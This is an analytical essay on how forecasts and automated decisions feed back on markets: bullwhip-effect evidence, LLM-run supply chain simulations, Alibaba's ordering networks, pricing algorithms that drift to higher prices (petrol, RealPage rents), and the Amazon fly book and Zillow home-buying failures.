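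The warning concerned a port between the factory and the importer, which took the distributor's place in the chain. On day 11 all four firms learned that the port had a 50 percent chance of closing for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 either raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent. A closure would hold up 12 units, so the expected shortfall was initially six. Under the most successful rule, only the importer ordered extra stock in advance, and it ordered three units, half the expected shortfall. This saved very little. Over ten demand paths the saving could easily have been due to chance, though a test on 1,000 paths confirmed a small gain.

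Three of the four models overreacted. When the update pointed towards a closure, the Sol, Sonnet and Opus chains ordered 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 times as many extra units as a chain whose importer prepared for the full expected shortfall. The rise in cost was clearly more than chance only for Opus and Sonnet, whose chains paid more on all ten paths. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly.

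In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock before and during the closure, when the importer couldn't replace it. If the port closed after a storm warning, the importer's cumulative backlog over the run was three times as large as in the same closure without a warning.

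## What company data show about order swings and automated ordering

In Sterman's Beer Games, the factory's orders had 45 times the variance of customers' purchases. Company accounts show much smaller swings, and some industries take in goods more steadily than they sell them.

Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, compared the goods flowing into whole US industries with what those industries sold. Wholesale industries amplified swings in demand, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers also didn't face much more volatile demand than retailers, though they would have if swings grew at every stage.

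Seasonality explains much of this. A toy maker knows sales will peak before Christmas, so it can start building stock in the summer. Cachon and colleagues found that highly seasonal industries tend to smooth demand swings, while industries without strong seasons tend to amplify them. Of their 75 industries, 39 amplified swings in the raw data, and 61 did after seasonal adjustment.

Bray and Mendelson studied individual companies instead, using quarterly accounts from 1974 to 2008. They found amplification at 65 percent of firms. The variance of orders exceeded the variance of demand by 15.8 percent on average and by 6.7 percent at the median firm, or bullwhip ratios of 1.16 and 1.07. Firms differed so much that only 24 percent had an excess between half and twice the average. Case studies of single companies are therefore a poor guide to the typical firm, especially since researchers are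 more likely to write about companies with large swings.

The table splits the average excess into a part from seasonal changes and a part from all other changes in demand. All figures are percentages of demand variance. The parts don't add up exactly because Bray and Mendelson trimmed extreme values.

| Sector | Seasonal changes | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −12.5 | 8.3 | −3.2 |
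| Wholesale | −3.6 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| Manufacturing | −3.9 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Mining, oil and gas | −1.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Every sector smoothed seasonal swings in demand and amplified the other swings. In retail, the smoothing outweighed the amplification. General merchandise stores, which have a large Christmas peak, had 27 percent less variance in their orders than in their sales. The ratio of order variance to sales variance can therefore be close to 1 because two large effects cancel out, and a firm with a ratio above 1 may still be smoothing. Bray and Mendelson (2013), in *Disentangling Production Smoothing from the Bullwhip Effect*, measured smoothing separately and found that car makers do a significant amount of it.

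### Why industries look steadier than firms

Combining firms' data can hide amplification. Suppose a toy maker's monthly sales have a variance of 100, of which 40 is seasonal and 60 is random. The firm halves the seasonal variance in its orders to 20 and raises the random variance to 90, so its orders have a variance of 110 and its ratio of order variance to sales variance is 1.1. When ten such firms are added together, their seasonal peaks coincide, so the seasonal variance grows a hundredfold, but their random swings partly cancel, so the random variance grows only tenfold. The industry's sales then have a variance of 4,600 and its orders 2,900, which gives a ratio of 0.63 even though every firm amplifies.

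Bray and Mendelson found this pattern when they combined the firms in their sample. The average excess fell from 15.8 percent for single firms to 5.5 percent for narrowly defined industries, then to 1.2 percent and −1.7 percent as they widened the industry definition. The relevant figure depends on how much of the industry a supplier serves. A supplier that sells to all ten toy makers faces the industry's combined orders, while a supplier with a single customer faces all of that customer's swings.

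Aggregation probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When Bray and Mendelson applied their measure to the industry data from Cachon and colleagues, the average excess was still 11 percent. Their measure compares the levels of orders and sales, while Cachon and colleagues compared growth rates. An average can also be well above zero when only about half of the industries amplify, if those that do amplify strongly.

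Combining weekly data into longer periods also hides amplification. In the long run, the variance of the coffee shop's weekly orders is 2.5 times that of its weekly sales. For 13-week totals, the ratio is only about 1.5, because many of the extra orders and the cuts that follow them fall in the same quarter and offset each other. Bray and Mendelson checked for this effect by combining monthly industry data into quarters, which barely changed their result. However, monthly data can't show swings within a month, and the UK dairy product's ratio of 7.68 came from weekly data.

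### Deliveries in place of orders

The theory is about orders, which company accounts don't list, so both studies estimate them from sales and inventories. If a firm sells goods that cost it $100 million and its inventory grows by $20 million, it must have bought or made $120 million worth of goods, and that figure is used as the estimate of its orders.

The substitute works badly in a shortage. In the earlier rationing example, each coffee shop ordered 150 bags and received 60, but its accounts would show only the 60. A phantom order that the buyer later cancels does not appear in them either, so these studies probably understate the swings that suppliers see when goods are scarce. *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) separates shipping, manufacturing and ordering to find where within a firm the amplification arises.

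Using sales in place of demand can cause the opposite error, because stockouts cap sales, making demand look steadier than it was and the ratio too high. Bray and Mendelson tested for this by sorting each firm's quarters by starting stock. If stockouts were inflating the result, the excess should have been largest when stocks were low, but it was 13 percent in the quarters with the least stock and 24 percent in those with the most. This suggests that stockouts didn't inflate the result, but the evidence is indirect because the accounts don't show when a firm ran out.

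A third approach compares the accounts of two firms that trade with each other. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* links 5,494 US buyers and suppliers using disclosures that companies must make about their major customers. It reports an average ratio of 1.90, far above Bray and Mendelson's 1.16. But a supplier's accounts also cover its other customers, so some of the extra variance may be unrelated to the buyer in the pair.

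### What do the swings cost?

*Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* cites earlier research for the claim that the bullwhip effect changes profitability by 10 to 30 percent. If losses of that size were typical, they should be visible in a large sample of companies.

Singhal and Wu (2024), in *The Bullwhip Effect and Stock Returns*, examined how the bullwhip effect related to stock returns at about 7,200 listed firms between 1985 and 2018, using about 64,000 yearly observations. Nearly all the estimated effects on returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The few exceptions were only marginally significant and disappeared under other methods. They also had the opposite sign from the one expected, with higher returns at firms that amplified demand swings more. The lack of a clear effect held across firm sizes, industries and periods.

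Stock returns can miss the cost of order swings, because if investors already know about the swings, the share price reflects that cost and later returns need not suffer. But Singhal and Wu also checked companies' accounts. They found no significant relationship between amplification and return on assets, and no convincing one between amplification and how fully firms used their capacity. Profit margins were slightly higher at firms that amplified more, but the difference was too small to matter. The only sign of harm was some evidence of lower inventory turnover, the number of times a year a firm sells its average inventory.

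Suppliers may bear part of the cost instead, so Singhal and Wu also traced the effect from customers to suppliers. They again found no significant link to returns. Quarterly accounts record orders only crudely, so errors in measuring the swings could hide a modest effect.

Some firms may also amplify swings in demand because doing so costs them least. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm chooses between letting its stock fluctuate and letting its production fluctuate. Amplifying is the best policy if errors in stock are expensive enough compared with errors in production capacity, and if news about demand tends to move demand in the same direction for several periods. Steadier orders therefore need not lower costs, as noted earlier. A loss of 10 to 30 percent is hard to believe as a typical figure, though it may be right for some companies.

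### Did better information reduce the swings?

The average excess in Bray and Mendelson's sample was a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. They split the sample at 1995 because economists often date the start of the information age to that year, when computer prices began to fall faster. The timing fits the idea that better information steadies orders, but many other things changed as well. Among the 492 firms with long enough records before and after 1995, manufacturers' excess fell by about 12 percentage points. Wholesalers also bought computers, but their excess rose by about 17 points, though the rise was only marginally significant.

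In 2000 Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, began an overhaul that included sharing sales data rapidly with its suppliers. Leaving out seasonal changes, the variance of its orders exceeded the variance of demand by about 80 percent before 2000 and by about 3 percent afterwards. Bray and Mendelson also credit a promise not to change an order for three months after placing it. But their data end in 2008 and the newspaper report they cite for the promise dates from 2010, so the promise may have contributed little to the fall. Caterpillar is also a single company, which the researchers picked as an example of success.

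Neither case involved a forecaster that learned from data on its own. No published study, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have compared how much a supplier's incoming orders varied before and after a customer introduced one. The studies of automated ordering measure the customer's stock, its managers' behaviour, or supplier outcomes that only partly reflect order swings.

### Alibaba's ordering system

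Alibaba has published the most detailed account of automated ordering at a large company. In the system Liu and colleagues described in 2023, the algorithm's orders were final, whereas human buyers could previously ignore its advice. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that the main trial, on the company's Tmall platform, ran from August 2020 to November 2021.

One version of the algorithm learned how suppliers respond to large orders. During a lockdown, for example, it might estimate that an order of twice the normal size would take 30 percent longer to arrive and that the fill rate, the share of the order delivered, would drop by 20 percent. If the supplier normally delivers everything, a buyer who doubles an order from 100 units to 200 would receive only 160, and receive them late. A forecaster who assumes a fixed delivery time would miss this. In performative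 prediction terms, the algorithm estimated part of its own distribution map.

Chicago Booth reports that products managed by human buyers had both larger orders and more stockouts during the disruption. The researchers attribute the stockouts to the longer waits that large orders caused. This is plausible, but human buyers concentrated on fast-selling products while the algorithms took over slow-selling ones, so the fast sellers may instead have run out because customers in lockdown wanted them. For products with sales of $10 million a day, the estimated gain from an algorithm that modeled the supplier was $31 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of sales, compared with $19 million for a version that didn't.

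Alibaba has since replaced this system. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network that by October 2025 placed the orders for all the products that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The network sets a target from past and forecast demand, and the order-up-to rule turns that target into an order. This makes it hard for the system to leave out goods already on order, as Beer Game players do. In a test on company data, a network trained the same way but without this structure held more stock, and the share of days on which products were out of stock was 10 percentage points higher.

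The company reports three results from actual use:

| Period | Comparison | Change in days of stock | Change in stockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products against the other 90%, before and after | −9.5 | −0.83 points |
| April 2025 | Actual results against a simulation of the old system | −1 for imported, −2 for domestic products | No clear difference |
| July–August 2025 | Imported products against the same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

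The large effect in 2024 is the least convincing because Alibaba picked products for the pilot whose inventory performance was poor, and such products tend to improve whatever a company does. The estimate for April 2025 is smaller and more credible, although it depends on how well the simulation reproduces the old system. Alibaba values that reduction in stock at 350 million yuan, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in capital costs.

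Alibaba aims to retrain the network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so from the second retraining on, almost all the training data come from a period when the network was placing the orders. Sales understate demand when a product sells out, so Alibaba estimates demand on those days from how early the product ran out. This method doesn't work if the shelf was empty all day. Alibaba can still count stockout days, though, and they didn't become noticeably more common as stock fell. This is some evidence that the network isn't in a downward spiral like the airline's, though two months of data can't rule out a slow one.

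The network is trained on past demand with a fixed delivery time, however much it orders. This leaves out the supplier's response, which the earlier system was built to learn. Xie and colleagues say that, in their experience, a simple model improves training enough to outweigh the loss of realism. That may be true in normal times but not in a shortage, when large orders slow deliveries.

The system could make suppliers' work easier or harder. A better forecast may need fewer corrections, but the order-up-to rule passes every change in the target on to the supplier in full. Alibaba should have the data to settle this, because 13 percent of domestic products had not yet switched in April 2025. It could compare how much the variance of its orders, relative to sales, changed for products that switched and for those that didn't.

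### When managers change the order

Most automated systems only propose an order, and a manager can change it. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* studied 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quiet ones, which probably steadied daily deliveries. They seem to have had good reasons, because the system did not account for the cost of unpacking goods or the extra sales that fuller shelves can bring. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels.

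*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment with store managers, found less helpful changes to automated orders. Managers delayed orders that the system recommended, placed others that it didn't, and tended to increase the quantities. They followed the system least for products with the most precise forecasts, probably because demand for those products was easy to predict and they trusted their own judgement. Changes like these can cause swings in supplier orders that don't come from customer demand.

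Managers can also undo the system's correction for sales lost to stockouts. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers perishable goods at an upmarket European chain. Managers there cut 14.6 percent of the system's proposed orders when a product had not run out in the previous week and 20.7 percent when it had, although a stockout would seem to be a reason to order more. The study attributes this to managers mistaking sales before the stockout for total demand, so the orders proposed by a system that allows for lost sales seem too large to them.

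These cuts made another stockout more likely. Managers' attachment to their usual order size explained more cuts than stockouts did, but the cuts after stockouts did more damage. In a simulation on further data, blocking cuts after a stockout reduced stockouts and raised inventory costs only slightly. A manager can therefore make the coat shop's error even if the software avoids it.

### Digital firms and their suppliers

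Studies of many companies measure technology more loosely. *Mitigating bullwhip effect in supply chains by engaging in digital transformation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,159 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2016 to 2020, with 8,540 yearly observations. Firms that went further in digital transformation amplified swings in demand less, though the link was weaker for firms that depended on a few large customers. The result was statistically significant, but with so many observations even a small effect can be. Digital transformation also includes far more than forecasting. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for Chinese manufacturers that adopted blockchain, a shared record of transactions that makes no forecasts. Sharing information may therefore explain part of the benefit in both studies.

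Both studies measure amplification at the firm that adopted the technology. *Mitigating the bullwhip effect through digital transformation* (Huang, Qiao and Zhao, 2025) examines the firm's suppliers, but it studies how much risk they take rather than amplification.

The closest evidence on AI comes from a 2025 working paper by Shucheng Miao, Christopher Tang and colleagues, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI*. They counted job advertisements for AI skills at 239 listed US manufacturers and compared them with inventory turnover at 796 of the manufacturers' suppliers. Suppliers turned over their stock faster if their customers were hiring for AI, even if the suppliers used no AI themselves. The link was stronger after two years and in supply chains spread over many places. The summary doesn't give the size of the gain.

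Miao and colleagues argue that AI helps manufacturers forecast and plan, so their suppliers receive steadier orders and need less stock. They measured manufacturers' job advertisements and suppliers' inventory turnover, but not the orders suppliers received. A growing manufacturer is likely to advertise more jobs of every kind and buy more from its suppliers. If a supplier's sales rise faster than its stock, its turnover increases even if its orders are as erratic as before.

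## Field studies of pricing algorithms that learn demand

A firm that sets prices needs to know how many sales it would lose by charging more. It usually estimates this from its own past prices and sales. If its competitors changed their prices in the same weeks, perhaps with similar software, the estimate partly reflects those changes.

### Two car parks

Suppose two neighbouring car parks have no cost per car, and each sells

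weekly tickets = 600 − 100 × own price + 50 × rival's price.

If both car parks charge $4, each sells 400 tickets, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price. Economists call $4 the Nash price, and it is the competitive benchmark here. A single owner of both would charge $6.

Neither car park operator knows the equation, and each has records of only its own prices and sales. The two happen to have charged the same price every week, $5 in some weeks and $6 in others. Each sold 350 tickets at $5 and 300 at $6, so each estimates that charging an extra dollar reduces its sales by 50 tickets, and calculates that $6 earns the most. Each then charges $6 and sells 300 tickets, exactly as forecast.

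In fact, a car park that raises its price alone loses 100 tickets per dollar. If one car park cut its price to $4.50 while the other stayed at $6, it would sell 450 tickets and take $2,025 a week instead of $1,800. But its own estimate predicts only 375 tickets and $1,688, so it keeps its price at $6. Like the coat shop's forecast, the estimate is performatively stable.

If the two prices have varied independently, each car park correctly estimates that it sells 100 fewer tickets for each dollar it adds to its price, even though it omits the rival's price. When the rival charges $6 on average, each finds that its own best price is $4.50. If both switch to $4.50, keep testing prices independently and use only their latest data, they next choose about $4.13, then about $4.03, and eventually $4.

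The table shows where prices settle if the past relationship between the two prices persists in the data.

| Rival's average price change when own price was $1 higher | Estimated tickets lost per $1 | Price both settle on | Weekly revenue each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$1.00 | 150 | $3.00 | $1,350 |
| None | 100 | $4.00 | $1,600 |
| +$0.50 | 75 | $4.80 | $1,728 |
| +$1.00 | 50 | $6.00 | $1,800 |

Some revenue management specialists had conjectured that a demand model that leaves out competitors might still account for them, because firms collect their data while competing. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) examined this for two sellers in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. In the car park example, if each seller already knew that it loses 100 tickets for every dollar it adds to its price, and estimated only the overall level of demand,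 prices would converge to $4. If each knew that the overall level was 600 tickets and estimated only the loss per dollar, prices would converge to $6. If the sellers had to estimate both, prices could settle at many different levels, depending on the starting prices.

### Price tests that fall into step

This does not explain why independent firms' prices would move together. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers whose algorithms run their own price tests. Each algorithm adds a bonus for rarely tried prices to each price's average profit so far, then picks the price with the highest total. Neither takes the other's price into account. The sellers choose among 91 prices from 10 cents to $1. The competitive price is 40 cents, and a single owner of both sellers would charge 80 cents.

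After two million rounds, the median price was 47 cents when random noise in profits was greatest and 75 cents when it was smallest. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of the noisiest simulations and 69 percent of the least noisy ones. Without noise, two copies of an algorithm that have seen the same results make the same next choice. For a simplified case with two prices and no noise, Hansen and colleagues prove that the sellers charge the same price from the third round onwards, and almost always the high one in the long run. (They write that sellers overestimate their price sensitivity, but in the algebra of their online appendix sellers underestimate how many sales a higher price costs them, as the car parks do.)

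Real competitors rarely run identical algorithms that start at the same moment. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that prices can start to move together without these conditions. In their model, firms first test prices independently. Each firm then re-estimates demand every period from all its own data and charges the price that looks most profitable.

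The main numerical example in Baek and colleagues' paper uses the same equation as the car parks, in different units. If both car parks begin by testing prices around $3, their first estimates are right, and both raise their prices to about $3.75. Because they raise them at the same time, the two prices become correlated in the data. Each car park then underestimates how many ticket sales it would lose by charging more, and raises its price again. Baek and colleagues prove that once every firm is charging more than its own past average, none will drop back below its average. If the initial test prices varied very little, the price eventually reaches $6. If both car parks begin by testing prices around $5, they cut their prices at first, but this also creates a correlation, and their prices stay near $5.

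Small chance differences can determine where prices end up. In 2,500 simulation runs with initial test prices averaging the equivalent of $3.96, prices stayed near $4 in about a quarter of the runs and ended close to $6 in the rest.

Baek and colleagues also criticise Cooper and colleagues' finding that many prices are possible. That finding relies on starting data constructed to freeze prices at a chosen level, so it shows which prices can last but not which ones firms are likely to reach. Baek and colleagues' own result depends on the firms ending their tests. They cite two other papers from 2026 in which firms that keep testing independently return to the competitive price, unless something else links their prices.

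They also simulated 801 apartments in Boston, treating each as a separate firm and taking renters' preferences from an earlier study. Rents rose above the competitive level from most starting points. The rise was smallest when the first rents tested were close to that level, and it was smaller when each landlord varied its own rent more. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work in a realistic market, but they assumed that the rents observed in Boston were competitive, so it can't show whether the mechanism has raised actual rents.

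### German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no record of which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in pricing patterns typical of such software. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

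A station might also adopt the software because its local market is changing, and that change could affect its margin. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, because the headquarters' decision should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software raised margins just by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

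The result fits the car park example, in which a firm estimates demand correctly if its rival's price doesn't move with its own. It also fits algorithms that have learned to answer a rival's price cut with a price war. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats these as separate problems, one a statistical mistake and the other a collusive strategy. More varied price tests should correct the mistake, but probably wouldn't stop the price wars. The effect on margins alone doesn't show which problem occurred in Germany. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss a third possibility, that a software supplier coordinates the firms that use its product.

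### Rent-setting software

The third possibility is central to the dispute over RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data on which US management companies used such software between 2005 and 2019, and combined it with yearly rents and occupancy for individual buildings.

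During the recession of 2008–2010, users of the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than other landlords in the same city and quality range. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments. The lower rents in the recession are strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, since coordination would have pushed rents up. The higher rents in the recovery could come from either coordination or landlords responding to the market.

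To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities. They then tested whether rents were more consistent with each landlord maximising its own profit or with users of the same software maximising their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better among users of each of the two main products, but they found no significant coordination between the two groups. After RealPage bought the competing product in December 2017, the test for the combined group was inconclusive, perhaps because the two systems still ran separately.

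Calder-Wang and Kim don't know how the software produced this pattern. RealPage says it uses pooled, anonymised rent data to help estimate how demand responds to price, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of its recommendations. It is unclear whether the software uses the response to a rent increase by one landlord or by all its users. In the car park example, these responses are 100 and 50 tickets per dollar. If software estimated the response from periods when most users had raised prices together, it could arrive at 50 without anyone intending to coordinate.

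Shared information might also change rents without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to identify rents that are too high for information sharing to explain (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

Estimates of the cost differ. Calder-Wang and Kim put the extra markup at $25 a month per apartment. With 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.3 billion a year, although they report $1.5 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tries to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. A PYMNTS article gives a reason to expect a small effect. When most apartments are full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor, so there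 is less competition to suppress.

The court cases have not established how much pricing algorithms raised rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court approved settlements of renters' class actions. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that both sides settled to avoid the risk and cost of further litigation. The nearly $360 million is therefore not a court's estimate of the rent increase.

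In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a separate settlement with RealPage. It would stop the software from using competitors' nonpublic data when recommending rents, and allow such data in training only if they were at least 12 months old. The department's proposed terms for the property manager Willow Bridge are stricter and would also bar its software from pooling data from different owners (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026).

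These limits should make it harder for landlords to follow one another's current plans. They may do less to reduce errors in estimating demand, because year-old data still reflect rents that moved together, and the firms in Baek and colleagues' model misestimate demand even though they use only their own records.

### Higher prices, cycles and runaway prices

The German and American studies provide evidence of higher prices, but not of prices that keep cycling or rise without limit. In the car park example, each extra dollar on the rival's price raises a car park's best price by only 25 cents, so the two can't drive each other's prices up forever. Prices rise without limit only when sellers respond more strongly to each other, as in the case of two booksellers whose algorithms each set a price as a multiple of the other's.

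Neither study offers evidence of runaway prices, and both are less informative about cycles. Petrol margins could have swung around their higher average, and yearly rent data can't show cycles within a year. The software's users lowered rents in the recession and raised them in the recovery, but they were responding to the wider economy. A cycle like the one in the cobweb model would continue even if outside conditions stayed the same.

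### Getting a better estimate

Even a firm without competitors can misjudge how price affects demand if it changes prices when it expects demand to change. Suppose a car park normally sells 400 tickets a week at $4. Before a festival, it raises the price to $5 and sells 500 that week. From its records, the firm might conclude that charging a dollar more sells 100 more tickets, but at $4 it would have sold 600 that week.

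*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* describes this problem at nine European hotels, where software recommends room rates and managers decide when to change them. Managers usually follow the recommendations closely, but with a delay. During the delay, demand has changed but the price hasn't, so comparing bookings before and after the manager acts helps isolate the effect of the price. The method assumes that the software has all the information about demand that the manager has. Each hotel sells few rooms a day, which made a simple before-and-after comparison too noisy, so the researchers used a statistical model with many more controls.

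Random price changes don't depend on such delays, because they are unrelated to festivals or to competitors' plans. Hansen and colleagues' sellers tried a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charged the price that had been most profitable so far. The median price was 41 or 42 cents at every noise level, close to the competitive price of 40. The tests can also be cheap. If both car parks charge $4, one that randomly charges $3.50 or $4.50 for a week loses about $25 of its $1,600 revenue.

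Random tests work less well if the rival reacts immediately. If the rival matches every price change, even a random test will show a loss of only 50 tickets per dollar. That estimate is correct when the rival always matches, and $6 really is the car park's best price. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, prices were close to the single-owner level when one seller matched the other and sales were not too noisy.

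Firms also have little collective reason to correct the mistake. If only one car park learned the true response, it could raise its revenue from $1,800 to $2,025 a week, but if both learned it, each would earn $1,600. Hansen and colleagues therefore suggest that competing firms may jointly prefer to keep using models that omit their competitors.

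## Case reports of pricing and inventory failures

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon set their prices in response to each other's, and the price of a biology book reached $23,698,655.93. They responded to each other's prices about five times as strongly as the two car parks do.

### A book about flies

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recalls that a researcher in his lab wanted Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

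One round of this multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

so the price grows by about 27 percent a day and doubles roughly every three days. Eisen's figures fit these rules closely. Early on he saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds take that price to within $50 of the peak. For an ordinary starting price one can use $134.97, which is what bordeebook charged after the episode ended. The number of rounds from there to the peak is

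ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.268) ≈ 51,

or a little over seven weeks.

The growth was certain because zero is the only price that both rules leave unchanged. Any markup by bordeebook of more than 0.17 percent would have made the prices grow, though a smaller one would have done so more slowly. In the terms used for forecasts, b is about 1.27. An upper limit on the price would have stopped the growth, but smaller steps would not have.

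Neither seller was forecasting anything. Their rules ignored sales, so weeks without a buyer at a million dollars had no effect on the prices. Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price is fixed. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and added a margin because it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

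The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, probably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's pricing rule then lowered its price to $134.97.

Other simple rules push prices down. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers could use software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. Two sellers with that rule would each cut their price by $2 a round until one reached its minimum price.

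### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of home values, called Zestimates. In 2018 it also began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them, under the name Zillow Offers. To set its offers, it had to forecast each home's resale price three to six months ahead. According to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow wanted its result per home to stay within 2 percent of break-even. Instead it expected that result to fall from a gain of about 6 percent in the second quarter of 2021 to a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth.

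Zillow (2021) announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reports that the chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". The company also said that the business would have needed too much capital to reach a profitable size, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

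The new forecast was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. Three months later, Zillow (2022) reported write-downs of $405 million for the two quarters, $160 million less than it had expected, because homes had resold for more than forecast. The homes it sold in the fourth quarter still lost an average of $24,738 each before interest, and the division lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

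At least one of Zillow's competitors expected the housing market to slow. Glenn Kelman of Redfin said that his company began lowering its offers in March 2021 and by June assumed that homes would lose value before it could put them up for sale (RealTrends, 2021). Redfin's home-buying division roughly broke even in the third quarter. It sold only 388 homes, about an eighth as many as Zillow, and may simply have been lucky. Still, its result makes it harder to believe that Zillow failed because of a slowdown nobody could have foreseen.

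Investors who sued Zillow offer another explanation. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their allegation that managers, worried about falling behind competitors, added as much as 7 percent to the prices produced by the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts. Purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. If it is true, managers overruled the forecast, which may have been better than the company's results suggest. But an extra 7 percent would explain at most 7 of the 12 percentage points between the second quarter's gain and the fourth quarter's expected loss.

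A company that buys homes to resell can also lose money with forecasts that are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose Zillow offers exactly what it expects a home to fetch, and half its forecasts are $15,000 too high and half $15,000 too low. If owners accept 60 percent of the high offers and only 20 percent of the low ones, three quarters of the homes Zillow buys are overvalued, and it overpays by an average of $7,500 per home. Adverse selection can't easily explain the swing in Zillow's results, because owners were just as free to refuse low offers in the spring, when the company was making money. It may have become worse when Redfin cut its offers, since an owner with two bids would then have been more likely to choose Zillow's.

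### Did Zillow move the prices it forecast?

None of these explanations requires Zillow to have affected house prices, but its own purchases could have done so. A company that buys many homes in a neighbourhood may push up prices there, and an algorithm that learns from recent sales would then forecast even higher prices. When the company resells the homes, the extra supply pushes prices back down.

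Zillow probably bought too few homes to have a large effect on the national market. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Americans bought 6.1 million existing homes that year, or about 1.5 million a quarter, so Zillow's share was around 0.6 percent. Its share was higher in the few dozen areas where it operated, and perhaps much higher on some streets. But if its buying had held prices up, prices should have weakened when it stopped making offers and sold faster. In the fourth quarter it sold 8,353 homes rather than the planned 5,000, and got better prices than it expected. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because Zillow had been planning to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors, and homes sold that way don't compete for ordinary buyers.

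The Zestimate is public, so it might also affect sale prices. Zillow estimates that two thirds of the people who bought a home in 2021 used its sites or apps. If sellers and buyers take the Zestimate as a guide, a home with an estimate that is too high may sell for more, and that sale then becomes training data for the algorithm. Suppose each $10,000 of error moves the sale price by $3,000, and the next estimate for a similar home equals that sale price. The error would shrink from $10,000 to $3,000, then to $900. Researchers could measure the real effect by using updates to the algorithm, which change some homes' estimates overnight while the homes stay the same.

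This feedback is a poor explanation of the losses, whatever its size. A self-fulfilling estimate pulls the sale price towards the forecast, which would have made Zillow's errors smaller.

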